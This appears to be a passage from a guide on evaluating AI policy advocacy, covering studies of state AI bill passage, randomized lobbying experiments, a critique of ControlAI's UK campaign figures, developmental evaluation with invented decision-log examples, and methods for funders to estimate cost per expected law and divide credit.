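- a Democratic governor in a state that leans Republican.

A less technical workforce also appeared among the routes by which bills avoid outright failure. In states with such a workforce, bills apparently tend to stay pending rather than pass or fail.

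This is the closest published QCA to what advocates would want, but it offers little evidence about advocacy because none of its six conditions describes a bill or a campaign. The six conditions also produce 64 possible combinations, more than 50 states can fill. The researchers speculate that rich Democratic states stall because technology companies persuade legislators to slow the bills down, but testing this would take lobbying records. The analysis also doesn't separate differences between states from differences between kinds of bill, so a state could have a high success rate merely because its legislators prefer bills that are easy to pass. By the researchers' count, 38.6 per cent of bills on how government manages AI had passed, compared with 15.5 per cent of bills on transparency.

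Statistical studies have similar trouble separating causes from things that accompany them. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy, cites a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped by giving legislators expert advice. But a legislature that already wants to regulate AI has more reason to set up a committee, so the committee may simply reflect the interest that produced the law. An evaluator could check the order of events in a few states and whether the committees' recommendations appear in the bills.

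CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier AI bills up to June 2026 without a truth table. It finds that the most pro-regulatory versions failed and that modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit this pattern. Illinois fits it less well. Its law requires annual audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 the year before, yet the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. A bill's strictness may matter less once other states have acted and large developers have accepted the general approach.

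Timing could also explain part of the pattern. Gluck and colleagues found that in 2025 state legislators moved from broad frameworks towards narrower transparency bills. If later bills were both narrower and more likely to pass because public concern had grown, narrow scope would appear to help even if it made no difference. The experiments in *GPS-Bench* also suggest that timing matters, because language models predicted passage better when they were also given earlier events related to the bill. Comparing only bills from the same year, or adding the year as a condition, would partly test this explanation.

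### Bills that copy one another

QCA treats every case as a separate piece of evidence, but legislators often copy from other bills or from model bills, which are templates drafted by advocacy, policy or industry organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Making sense of AI policy using computational tools* discusses this copying and describes how the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and Brown University compared 1,804 state and federal bills. Twenty states had comprehensive consumer privacy statutes by January 2026, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most follow Virginia's pattern. A researcher who counted these statutes as 20 independent decisions to forbid private lawsuits would greatly overstate the evidence.

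It is unclear how common copying is in AI law. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper on more than 600 bills, found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Copying matters more for frontier bills, because California's law served as a model for Illinois, New York adopted its text, and Massachusetts legislators introduced a copy. The California, Illinois and New York laws share a compute threshold and a set of main duties, and much of that agreement may come from a single bargain in Sacramento.

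An evaluator can compare the texts, group related bills into families, and repeat the analysis with one bill from each family. In the demonstration, California, New York and Illinois would count as one case, and the recipe of narrow scope and an earlier model law would lose both of its supporting cases. A less severe check leaves out one family at a time.

Copying can also be the influence an evaluator is looking for. A group that wrote a template and persuaded legislators in five states to introduce it has had influence in all five, even though those states count as only one test of whether the template's contents help a bill pass. To credit the group, the evaluator would need to learn how the text reached each legislator, because some may have taken it from another state's website without hearing from the group.

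### Bills that nobody introduced

Databases omit bills that were never introduced, which may happen because a legislator expects defeat or because a company persuades the sponsor to drop the bill. If developers are good at stopping broad bills early, the broad bills that remain will have unusually strong support, and broad scope will seem to hurt a bill's chances less than it does.

Studying separately which states introduce bills can reveal part of this selection. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that states introduced many AI bills if they had either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high incomes and a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states introduced few. A Republican state that does introduce a frontier bill may therefore be unusual in other ways, such as having a determined sponsor,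 and its success would be a poor guide to what would happen in neighbouring states.

The better remedy is to list cases from the drafting stage. An evaluator can ask safety groups, rights groups and trade associations which drafts they offered to legislators in a given year, and ask legislative staff which requests for a bill went no further. Each draft counts as a case, even if it was never introduced. The list will still be incomplete, because companies have little reason to describe the bills they stopped, but it would include some of the defensive victories that a database of introduced bills leaves out.

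## Using experiments and comparison campaigns

Evaluators soon run out of bills to compare, but a single legislature has dozens or hundreds of members, and each member's vote is a separate response. If a campaign chooses at random which members to contact, the contacted and uncontacted members should differ only by chance in party, district and earlier opinions. The uncontacted members therefore show roughly what the others would have done without the contact. Evaluators can estimate a counterfactual this way if there are many legislators, the campaign can contact some and not others, and someone records the same response for all of them.

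The estimate is a subtraction:

effect = share of the contacted group voting yes − share of the control group voting yes

If 36 of 60 contacted legislators vote for a bill and 27 of the 60 others do, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points (60% minus 45%). The contacted group includes everyone the campaign meant to reach, even those who never opened the email, because dropping them would compare the most attentive legislators with everybody else. With groups this small and support near one half, chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 18 points in 19 out of 20 trials, so the 15-point gap could be luck.

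### Emails and calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire to test whether constituents' emails influence legislators' votes. The coalition's software directed supporters to write only to legislators in a randomly chosen group. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan 2023) estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) reports a sample of 120 legislators and an outcome of two votes, but it wrongly treats the 120 as the whole legislature. The lower house alone has 400 seats.

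*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such campaigns are worth the effort, puts the average at three emails per legislator. That is very few to produce a 20-point shift, although each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. In a trial this small, only large estimates can be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too high.

A second test took place in Michigan in 2011, while a health alliance was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. They first sorted legislators by chamber, party, sponsorship of the bill and other traits to keep the groups similar. Callers phoned constituents, read them a short account of the bill and, if they agreed, connected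 them to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote.

Extra calls did not increase the effect. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most issues that a few calls are enough. He expects smaller effects on prominent and polarising issues. A frontier AI bill that companies spend millions to fight is far more prominent than the Michigan bill was.

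Both trials had already been published when Naeve and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had found no such evaluation of a policy campaign. Even a search of several databases can therefore miss relevant work.

### Research from lobbyists

Professional lobbyists did worse in an experiment by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), *The Limits of Lobbying*. Three lobbyists in two unnamed states, one southern and one northern, gave randomly chosen legislators factual research on pending proposals.

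| Legislators | Who made contact | Form of contact | Response counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81, southern state | A disabled veteran who advocated for veterans | Briefing in person | Cosponsoring a bill |
| 210, northern state | A college's own lobbyist | Research sheet by email | Supportive tweet |
| 206, the same state a year later | The same lobbyist | Research sheet by email and post | Supportive tweet |
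| 196, the same state | President of a trade association of colleges | Email with economic forecasts | Supportive tweet |

None of the four experiments found that the lobbyist increased support. In the first three, the legislators who got the research were 1 to 3 points less supportive than the others, a gap that chance could explain. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted. That rules out a large effect on tweeting but doesn't show whether anyone's view of the programme changed.

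In the southern state, a legislative staffer gave the same briefings to another randomly chosen group, and support there did rise. The raw gap was over 10 points, but Camp and colleagues reduced their estimate to 4 because two bills that were popular anyway had by chance been assigned disproportionately to the staffer. The information could evidently persuade legislators, but they seem to have trusted it more from a nonpartisan employee than from an advocate. An AI group might therefore do better by getting its research to committee staff, and an evaluator who looked only at the group's meetings with legislators would miss that influence.

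These results don't show that lobbying is useless. In the second and third experiments, the lobbyist asked both groups to tweet and only the research sheet differed, so those trials tested only the effect of the sheet. The bills were also largely final, whereas lobbyists often work on the wording or on committee chairs. The northern trials left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist had to be sure of contacting them. Evaluators therefore learn little from those trials about lobbying party leaders, whose support may matter most.

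Setting and status probably matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. Magee describes another in which a group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as local donors instead of local constituents.

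### Trials of messages about AI

The largest trial on AI policy measured interest rather than votes. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. The six versions of the email combined a story, expert information or only background on the think tank with an emphasis on either technological competition or ethics. Compared with the background email, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information increased it by 28 per cent.

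Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The increases are also relative, so if 6 per cent of offices had engaged with the background email, a 34 per cent increase would bring the figure to 8 per cent. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) dates the emails to late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, and there are fewer such states now.

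Recent work has looked more at the public. Before its experiment begins, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how risky people think AI is and whether they think it needs regulation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers AI persuasion on political subjects in general. Its introduction reports that earlier studies found effects of 10 points or more on attitudes but almost never measured what people did.

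Attitudes and actions can move in opposite directions. In a climate experiment with 101,451 people that Magee summarises, warnings about threats to food and health made recipients more favourable to environmental action but cut petition signatures by 15 and 13 per cent respectively. An AI safety group that chose its most frightening message because it polled well could likewise improve attitudes while reducing action.

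### From votes to laws

A campaign can win votes without changing the result. New Hampshire's House passed a smoke-free law for restaurants and bars by 224 to 117, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law is…*. Suppose emails to 60 of those members had raised their support by 20 percentage points, adding 12 votes. Without the emails, the bill would still have passed by 212 to 129. The campaign group points to an election in which voters replaced three opposing senators with supporters. The Senate passed the bill by 17 to 7, and with three more opponents it would still have passed by 14 to 10. The three new senators did not decide that vote by themselves, though their election may have worried some colleagues.

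*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how often messages decide a vote by multiplying the change in support per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that a one-point shift reverses the outcome. For Michigan, the estimate is about 17,000 messages per changed outcome, with a range from 6,200 to 130,000. The essay describes its evidence as weak. The calculation also assumes that every message has some effect, although the extra calls in the Michigan trial had no detectable effect.

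Legislators also persuade one another. *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview from the Niskanen Center, covers research on members who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual cosponsors began voting with them more often on that committee's subject. This spillover distorts an experiment. If contact raises support from 50 to 62 per cent among contacted legislators, and they raise the control group's support from 50 to 56, the estimated effect is only 6 points even though the campaign gained votes in both groups. An evaluator can limit the problem by randomly choosing whole committees or regional delegations, but then has far fewer units to compare.

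Party discipline can hide an effect. When members vote as their leaders instruct, a call may change a member's mind but not the vote. A campaign that persuades a party leader may gain a hundred votes, but those votes appear in both groups, so the difference between the groups is zero. In the Michigan trial, the parties had no clear positions on the bill, but discipline may come to matter more for AI policy, which at first looked bipartisan in the United States. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in three states to study whether AI policy is becoming partisan.

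### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, briefs British parliamentarians and asks them to sign a statement. It did not choose them at random, so supporters have judged it against other campaigns. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, it had 125 signatories, with about three staff working on parliament. They rate this among the fastest and most resource-efficient British campaigns they found, and recommend more funding.

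Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which was founded by some ControlAI staff and collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. To their credit, the authors disclose these ties and invite criticism, but someone independent should still confirm the figures.

The reported conversion rate is about 48.5 per cent among politicians who did not already support the cause when they met ControlAI. Even if all 160 meetings were with different such politicians, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come from existing supporters or from people who signed without a meeting. ControlAI attributes five to ten signatures to emails from the public. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more sympathetic than those who decline, so the rate would probably fall if ControlAI met everyone.

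The ranking changes when the comparison covers only MPs. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 47 MPs. Four of the eight comparison campaigns counted MPs who had publicly taken a position on a particular policy:

| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
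| ControlAI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |

On this measure, ControlAI only matched Zero Hour, which had fewer parliamentary staff. The post's claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign conflicts with the post's own data. ControlAI did start without Zero Hour's 75,523 registered supporters or the People's Pledge's political connections. But the yearly averages may overstate ControlAI's relative pace, because Zero Hour could have recruited the supporters who were easiest to persuade in its first 16 months and slowed down later.

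The other four campaigns are harder to compare. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from councillors. Results UK counted members of parliamentary groups over 40 years, while the Conservative Environment Network asked MPs to affiliate with broad principles. The Big Ask's 412 signatories were MPs, but they signed a parliamentary motion, which the authors consider a low commitment.

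They rate ControlAI's own request as high, but an outsider might disagree. The statement attributes the concern about extinction to scientists and company leaders, calls superintelligence a threat to security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but it doesn't commit the signatory to a particular bill. The authors also treat the novelty of the issue as a disadvantage, although it may have helped that no party had yet told its MPs what position to take.

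The authors describe all eight comparators as well-known and relatively successful. This selection makes the test of recruitment speed harder for ControlAI, since unsuccessful campaigns were probably slower. It is a more serious problem for predicting whether the signatures will lead to policy, because the list may omit campaigns that gathered a hundred signatures and then achieved nothing.

So far the results beyond signatures are two debates in the House of Lords, approval for a third debate in Westminster Hall, and an amendment called NC12. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with the group's input, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026 to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In May the House had not yet considered it, so the post was premature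 in calling the tabling the first time that Parliament "has considered" such powers. MPs can table an amendment without the majority needed to adopt it.

The post also compares ControlAI's access to ministers with industry's. It counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI for industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister, and none at that department. The post gives the department's ratio of industry to other voices as 8.7 to 1, but its count of 28 meetings with non-industry voices would make the ratio 11.2 to 1, so the two figures probably use different categories. Industry had far more access on either figure. ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, so the comparison is little help in judging how well it did.

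### Building a better comparison

An evaluator would begin by writing a rule for which campaigns count. The rule might include every organisation that asked individual MPs to support a named change in national policy between 2010 and 2025. The evaluator would then use parliamentary motions, archived campaign websites and MPs' own records of requests to list the campaigns, including those that closed after a few months. The evaluator would publish the rule and the list before collecting results, so that nobody could later drop an inconvenient case.

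The evaluator then records the same two outcomes for every campaign: how many sitting MPs signed within 16 months of the first request, and whether the government or Parliament adopted the policy within five years. Suppose the list has 40 campaigns, and ten of them signed up at least 45 MPs within the 16 months. If two of those ten and three of the other 30 got their policy adopted, the success rates are 20 and 10 per cent. A funder could use these rates as a starting point for judging ControlAI's prospects, though with so few successes the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

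ControlAI could learn more by sending its next invitations in random order. Three people can't brief a whole parliament at once, so most members would have to wait anyway. The evaluator would compare members invited early with those still waiting, on something Parliament records for every member, such as written questions about AI. Signatures wouldn't work, because ControlAI asks only some members to sign. If a briefing made members 10 percentage points more likely to ask a question, and half of those invited accepted, the groups would differ by about 5 points, which would take several hundred members to detect. The US Congress may be a better place to try this, because by May 2026 ControlAI had briefed only 18 of its 535 voting members, along with staff in more than 90 offices.

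## Evaluating a campaign while its strategy changes

A trial of emails or briefings works only if the campaign keeps its tactic steady until the results arrive. Campaigners often can't wait that long, because a bill's text changes or an election replaces half the committee. Developmental evaluation suits campaigns like these. An evaluator joins the team, collects evidence for its next decision, and expects the goals and methods to change.

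### The cook, the guests and the market

Michael Quinn Patton came up with the name "developmental evaluation" during an argument with a client. Patton (2010) recalls in *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* that he had a five-year contract with a programme that trained community leaders in rural Minnesota. The first half was for formative evaluation, which helps staff improve a programme, and the second was for summative evaluation, which judges whether the programme works. When he told the staff to stop making changes so that he could test a stable model, they refused because the communities they served kept changing. Patton improvised a third kind of evaluation, and the arrangement lasted more than six years. He never carried out a summative evaluation or wrote a final report, although the foundation's board still had to decide whether to keep paying.

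Patton borrows an image from the evaluation theorist Bob Stake, who said that evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests do. Developmental evaluation starts earlier, while the cook is still at the market deciding what to make. A safety group that runs the same course for legislative staff every spring can use formative and summative evaluation. If the group is also fighting a federal bill, that campaign may need developmental evaluation, because the group may have to replace its main demand within a week.

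Quick feedback alone doesn't make an evaluation developmental. In Patton's example, police who move officers to wherever crime is rising use fresh data to run an existing system. They would need developmental evaluation if they were inventing a response to a gang that kept adapting to them. He also warns that the approach suits only a small, demanding set of situations, where nobody knows what will work and the main parties disagree about what to do.

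Patton goes too far when he argues that counterfactuals are meaningless in complex situations because too many things change at once. A team that moves a lobbyist from the House to the Senate expects this to work better than leaving her in the House. The team may never be able to measure the difference, but it can write down what it expected from each choice.

### A funder that changed course

The Hewlett Foundation's Madison Initiative is a well-documented example. In March 2014 the foundation approved $50 million over three years for the initiative, which aimed to strengthen American democracy, and Congress in particular, at a time of polarisation. Its evaluators, from the Center for Evaluation Innovation, worked closely with the foundation's team. They collected anonymous criticism of the plan from 17 outside experts, surveyed grantees in 2015 about which lines of work looked promising,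 and combined their findings in a 2016 report.

The board approved another $100 million less than a week after that year's presidential election, but told the staff they might have to redefine the problem. The staff spent 2017 reassessing the strategy and came to see digital disinformation as a reason to expand it. In March 2018 the board added combating disinformation to the initiative's aims, starting with research.

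The foundation's habit of reassessing its plans probably made this change easier. But the election prompted it, and the foundation doesn't say how much the evaluators' findings contributed. *Using Developmental Evaluation to Support Adaptive Strategies* (Coffman, Beer and colleagues, 2023) also describes the case, but its four authors include the initiative's former director and two people from the evaluators' organisation. The foundation also doesn't lobby, so its experience may not apply to a group that has to react to a bill overnight.

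### A routine for a small team

A campaign's aims are hard to reconstruct later without dated records. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) looked back at two years of AI safety advocacy and asked whether advocates had pushed for binding rules too early. Leicht would have preferred more work on government institutes that test AI models, which had met less resistance. But he concluded that the answer depended on what the advocates were aiming for. If they thought this was their only chance to win strong rules, they should have pushed harder. If they wanted to be well placed for later chances, they had antagonised too many people for too little. Notes from 2023 could have shown which aim each group had chosen.

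A small team could keep such notes with this routine:

1. A dated theory of change, on one page. The team keeps every old version.
2. A decision log. For each important choice, the team records the date, the option it rejected, its reasons, what it expects to see by when, and what would make it change course.
3. Regular reviews. Every three months, the team compares its expectations with events before it discusses what to do next. Bellwether interviews can supply some of the evidence.
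4. Triggers. The team lists the events that call for an extra review within days, such as new bill text, an election, a court ruling or the loss of a champion.
5. Debriefs. Within a week of an intense period, the evaluator interviews the people involved.

Coffman and Reed suggest asking in a debrief what set off the intense period, who decided how to respond, how allies heard about the decision, what worked and whether the result was good. They allow either a group discussion or separate interviews. Separate interviews are safer in a small organisation, where staff can quickly adopt the director's account of events.

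Keeping a log is also risky, because it contains the kind of information that the campaigners in Patton (2008) feared opponents would use against them. The team should leave out the names of confidential sources, limit who can read the log, and ask a lawyer which records the team must keep.

### Three entries from the fight over state AI laws

Suppose the digital rights group from the imagined state wants to stop Congress from overriding the AI law the group helped write. The log entries below are invented, but the events around them are real. The entries were written with hindsight, so they can show what a log looks like but can't prove that keeping one leads to better decisions.

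On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. It would have been easy to read the vote as a permanent victory. But senators might have objected only to the ten years, or to putting the moratorium in a budget bill, and some may have joined the majority once the result was clear. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, as instrumental in the defeat. If so, supporters of a moratorium could try again with terms that she and a few colleagues would accept. After a debrief, the group writes:

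> On 2 July 2025, we decided to move one of our two Washington staff to state work. We rejected moving both because the vote shows that a ten-year ban has little support, but not how senators would vote on a shorter one. We expect no new attempt in Congress by 31 December (70 per cent likely). We will change course if the White House or a party leader proposes preemption in a bill that Congress has to pass.

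The group's forecast failed on 18 November. Trump called on House Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill "or pass a separate Bill", and their majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen replied the same day that Congress should set strong national protections as a floor, which states could exceed. The group's trigger calls for a review, and it writes:

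> On 19 November 2025, we decided to bring our colleague back to Washington and ask for a federal floor. We rejected opposing every federal law because supporters of preemption have now tried twice in five months, and members who want some federal law need one they can vote for. Our goal changed from "no federal law overrides state AI laws" to "no federal law overrides stronger state AI laws". We put the chance that Congress leaves preemption out of the defence bill by 31 December at 75 per cent, and the chance that the White House acts without Congress by then at 40 per cent. We will change course if the defence bill's final text includes preemption.

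Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has argued ever since that the president has no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by May 2026 the Justice Department had set up the task force, but work at three other agencies had stalled.

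Federal officials could still pressure states without winning in court. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the senate, and concludes that the White House helped stop it. The order of events fits that conclusion, although Fiefia may have lacked the votes anyway. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A team that watched only Congress and the courts would have missed both events, so this group should add state legislatures to its triggers.

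Congress kept trying to preempt state AI laws. By March, Republican leaders wanted to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI and required the largest developers to undergo audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that software and technology trade associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to the preemption.

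The two members introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (interview with Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The group can log a timetable like this as a dated expectation, with its own probability beside it.

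The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that only weaker state laws would give way. The group writes:

> On 20 November 2026, we decided to stop opposing the bill and to lobby on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". We rejected the option of opposing the bill until the new Congress meets. We made this choice because the outline fits the goal we set in November 2025, but a court could decide that federal audits make up for weaker protection of contractors. We see a 45 per cent chance that a House committee will approve a bill with a floor by 30 June 2027. We will change course if the full text lets a federal agency cancel stronger state laws.

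The wording matters because Trahan had still not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At a panel on 1 December, the industry's representative still wanted one national standard, while Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed a law overriding state AI rules.

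The group can now score its forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three forecasts that have come due score 0.49, 0.06 and 0.36, an average of 0.30. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. Three forecasts are too few to show that the group has poor judgment, but they should make it less confident about the next one.

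### Can a changing strategy fail?

Patton wants the evaluator to support the team's values and vision, and to earn credibility through mutual respect rather than independence. An evaluator who works this way shouldn't also give the final verdict. The funder can appoint an outside judge at the start, pay them separately and keep them out of the strategy reviews. The judge should check the log against emails, drafts and opponents' accounts, because a team can omit its worst decisions from it.

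Shifting goals are harder to deal with. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Evaluation for the Way We Work*, Patton describes developmental evaluation as "decidedly not blame-oriented". People probably speak more freely when nobody is trying to assign blame. But if every missed goal is treated as a lesson, a funder can't tell whether a team is learning or drifting.

Devlin-Foltz and Fagen describe an evaluation of a campaign for better access to family planning in Tanzania. When the national government's budget and policies shifted, the campaign turned to district policies and the evaluators changed their indicators to match. That was sensible, but the final report should still list any national goal the campaign gave up and why.

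The digital rights group has the same problem. If Congress enacts Trahan's floor, the group will have achieved its November 2025 goal but missed its July 2025 goal. The judge should report both results, then ask whether the reason for the change was sound when the group wrote it down. The date helps the group because it shows that the group adopted the new goal a year before Trahan's outline, and so did not invent it to match her bill.

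For this to work, nobody may edit an old entry, and the judge should receive a copy every month. Each change of strategy should also cite a new fact that the judge can check, since "the context evolved" could excuse any change. Teams may still protect themselves by making easy predictions, so the judge can ask a neutral lobbyist to forecast the same events on the same day. If the lobbyist also put the chance of a defence bill without preemption at 75 per cent, the group's correct forecast shows no special insight. Even a better forecast than the lobbyist's wouldn't show influence. The judge needs process tracing to test for influence, and the log supplies dated evidence for it.

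A funder can also use developmental evaluation first and summative evaluation later. After revising its strategy in 2018, the Hewlett Foundation set out the outcomes it would use to assess the Madison Initiative through 2021 and said its evaluations would focus more on whether the work was having an effect.

### What the routine costs

This estimate is for an organisation with five staff in a fairly busy year:

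| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| One person keeps the log, an hour a week | 50 |
| Four reviews of two hours for everyone, with four hours' preparation each | 56 |
| Three extra reviews of one hour for everyone, with an hour's preparation each | 18 |
| Three debriefs of an hour per person, with four hours' writing each | 27 |
| Total | 151 |

That is about 19 working days, or less than 2 per cent of the staff's time. An outside judge who charged $1,000 a day for ten days would add $10,000 at the end. At the same rate, a consultant who joined the team one day a week would cost about $50,000 a year, which many small groups can't afford. A colleague who doesn't run the campaign can do that job instead, although they will be even less independent than a consultant.

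A two-person group can skip the formal reviews and keep only the theory of change and the log, which takes perhaps 15 minutes per major decision. They will be most tempted to skip entries while a bill is moving, so they could record a voice message on the day of a decision and type it up later under the original date.

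## Turning a finding of influence into a funding decision

In the imagined state, the foundation's evaluation found that the safety group's draft probably cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. That is a clear finding of influence, but the foundation can't decide from it alone whether to renew the grant, because getting incident reports up to 12 days sooner might be worth a great deal or very little.

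To decide, the foundation needs to know how much the next grant would change the chance of a result, what the result is worth, what the work costs, and what other groups and funders would do anyway. The next grant may also pay for different work from the last one. If the group now wants to campaign for compulsory audits, its skill at drafting will help, but the evaluation found no sign that the governor listened to the group.

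### The cost of an expected law

Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and raises a bill's chance of passing from 25 to 30 per cent. Twenty such campaigns would cost $40 million and produce one extra law on average.

cost per expected law = cost of the campaign ÷ increase in the probability of passage

The vote won't be enough to tell whether the campaign raised the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points. Even if it did, and the bill passes, the chance that the campaign made the difference is only one in six, because the bill would have passed without it in 25 of every 30 cases in which it passes.

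The increase is a guess, so the foundation should try a range, here from 0 to 10 points:

| Increase in the chance of passing | Cost per expected law |
|---|---|
| 0 points | No extra law at any price |
| 1 point | $200 million |
| 2.5 points | $80 million |
| 5 points | $40 million |
| 10 points | $20 million |

If every increase from 0 to 10 points is equally likely, the average is still 5 points and the cost per law is still $40 million. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that the campaign does nothing, the average falls to 2.5 points and the cost per law doubles to $80 million. The foundation has to average the increases before calculating the cost per law, because a campaign that might achieve nothing has no finite average cost per law.

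Whether $40 million is a good price depends on how much the law is worth. If the foundation values it at $100 million, the campaign breaks even by raising the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. If the foundation thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the law would do $50 million of harm instead of $100 million of good, the law's expected value is $55 million, and the campaign needs an increase of about 3.6 points to break even.

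If there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else would have paid for the same campaign, the foundation's money adds only 2.5 points. But if the foundation pays, a donor who would have funded the campaign can spend the $2 million on something else, which may also do some good.

The average cost per expected law can hide a poor return on the last dollars spent. For example, the campaign's first million might pay for drafting and a good lobbyist and add 4 points, while the second million pays for advertisements and adds 1. The whole campaign then costs $40 million per expected law, but the second million costs $100 million per expected law. A funder deciding whether to increase a grant needs the second figure, which an evaluation of the whole campaign rarely provides.

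### Dividing credit among several organisations

If two organisations were both needed to pass a law, each has full counterfactual credit, and the total is 200 per cent. If three organisations took part and any two would have been enough, the law would still have passed if any one of them had been absent. Each therefore has no counterfactual credit, although the law would have failed if none had taken part.

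The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the credit so that it always adds up to 100 per cent. It is calculated by listing every order in which the organisations could join the campaign one at a time. Each organisation's share is the fraction of those orders in which its arrival makes the law pass. With three organisations there are six orders. The second to arrive always completes the winning pair, and each organisation comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit.

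| Case | Counterfactual credit | Total | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two organisations, both necessary | 100% each | 200% | 50% each |
| Three organisations, any two enough | 0% each | 0% | 33.3% each |

A funder choosing whether to add or drop one grant, while everyone else carries on, should use the grant's counterfactual effect. It should estimate that effect in advance, because a useful backup can look worthless in hindsight. Suppose each of the three organisations has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing its part, and two are enough for success. With only two organisations, the chance of success is 64 per cent. With the third, it is about 90 per cent. At the time of the decision, the third organisation therefore added 26 percentage points to the chance of success, even if all three later delivered and it proved unnecessary.

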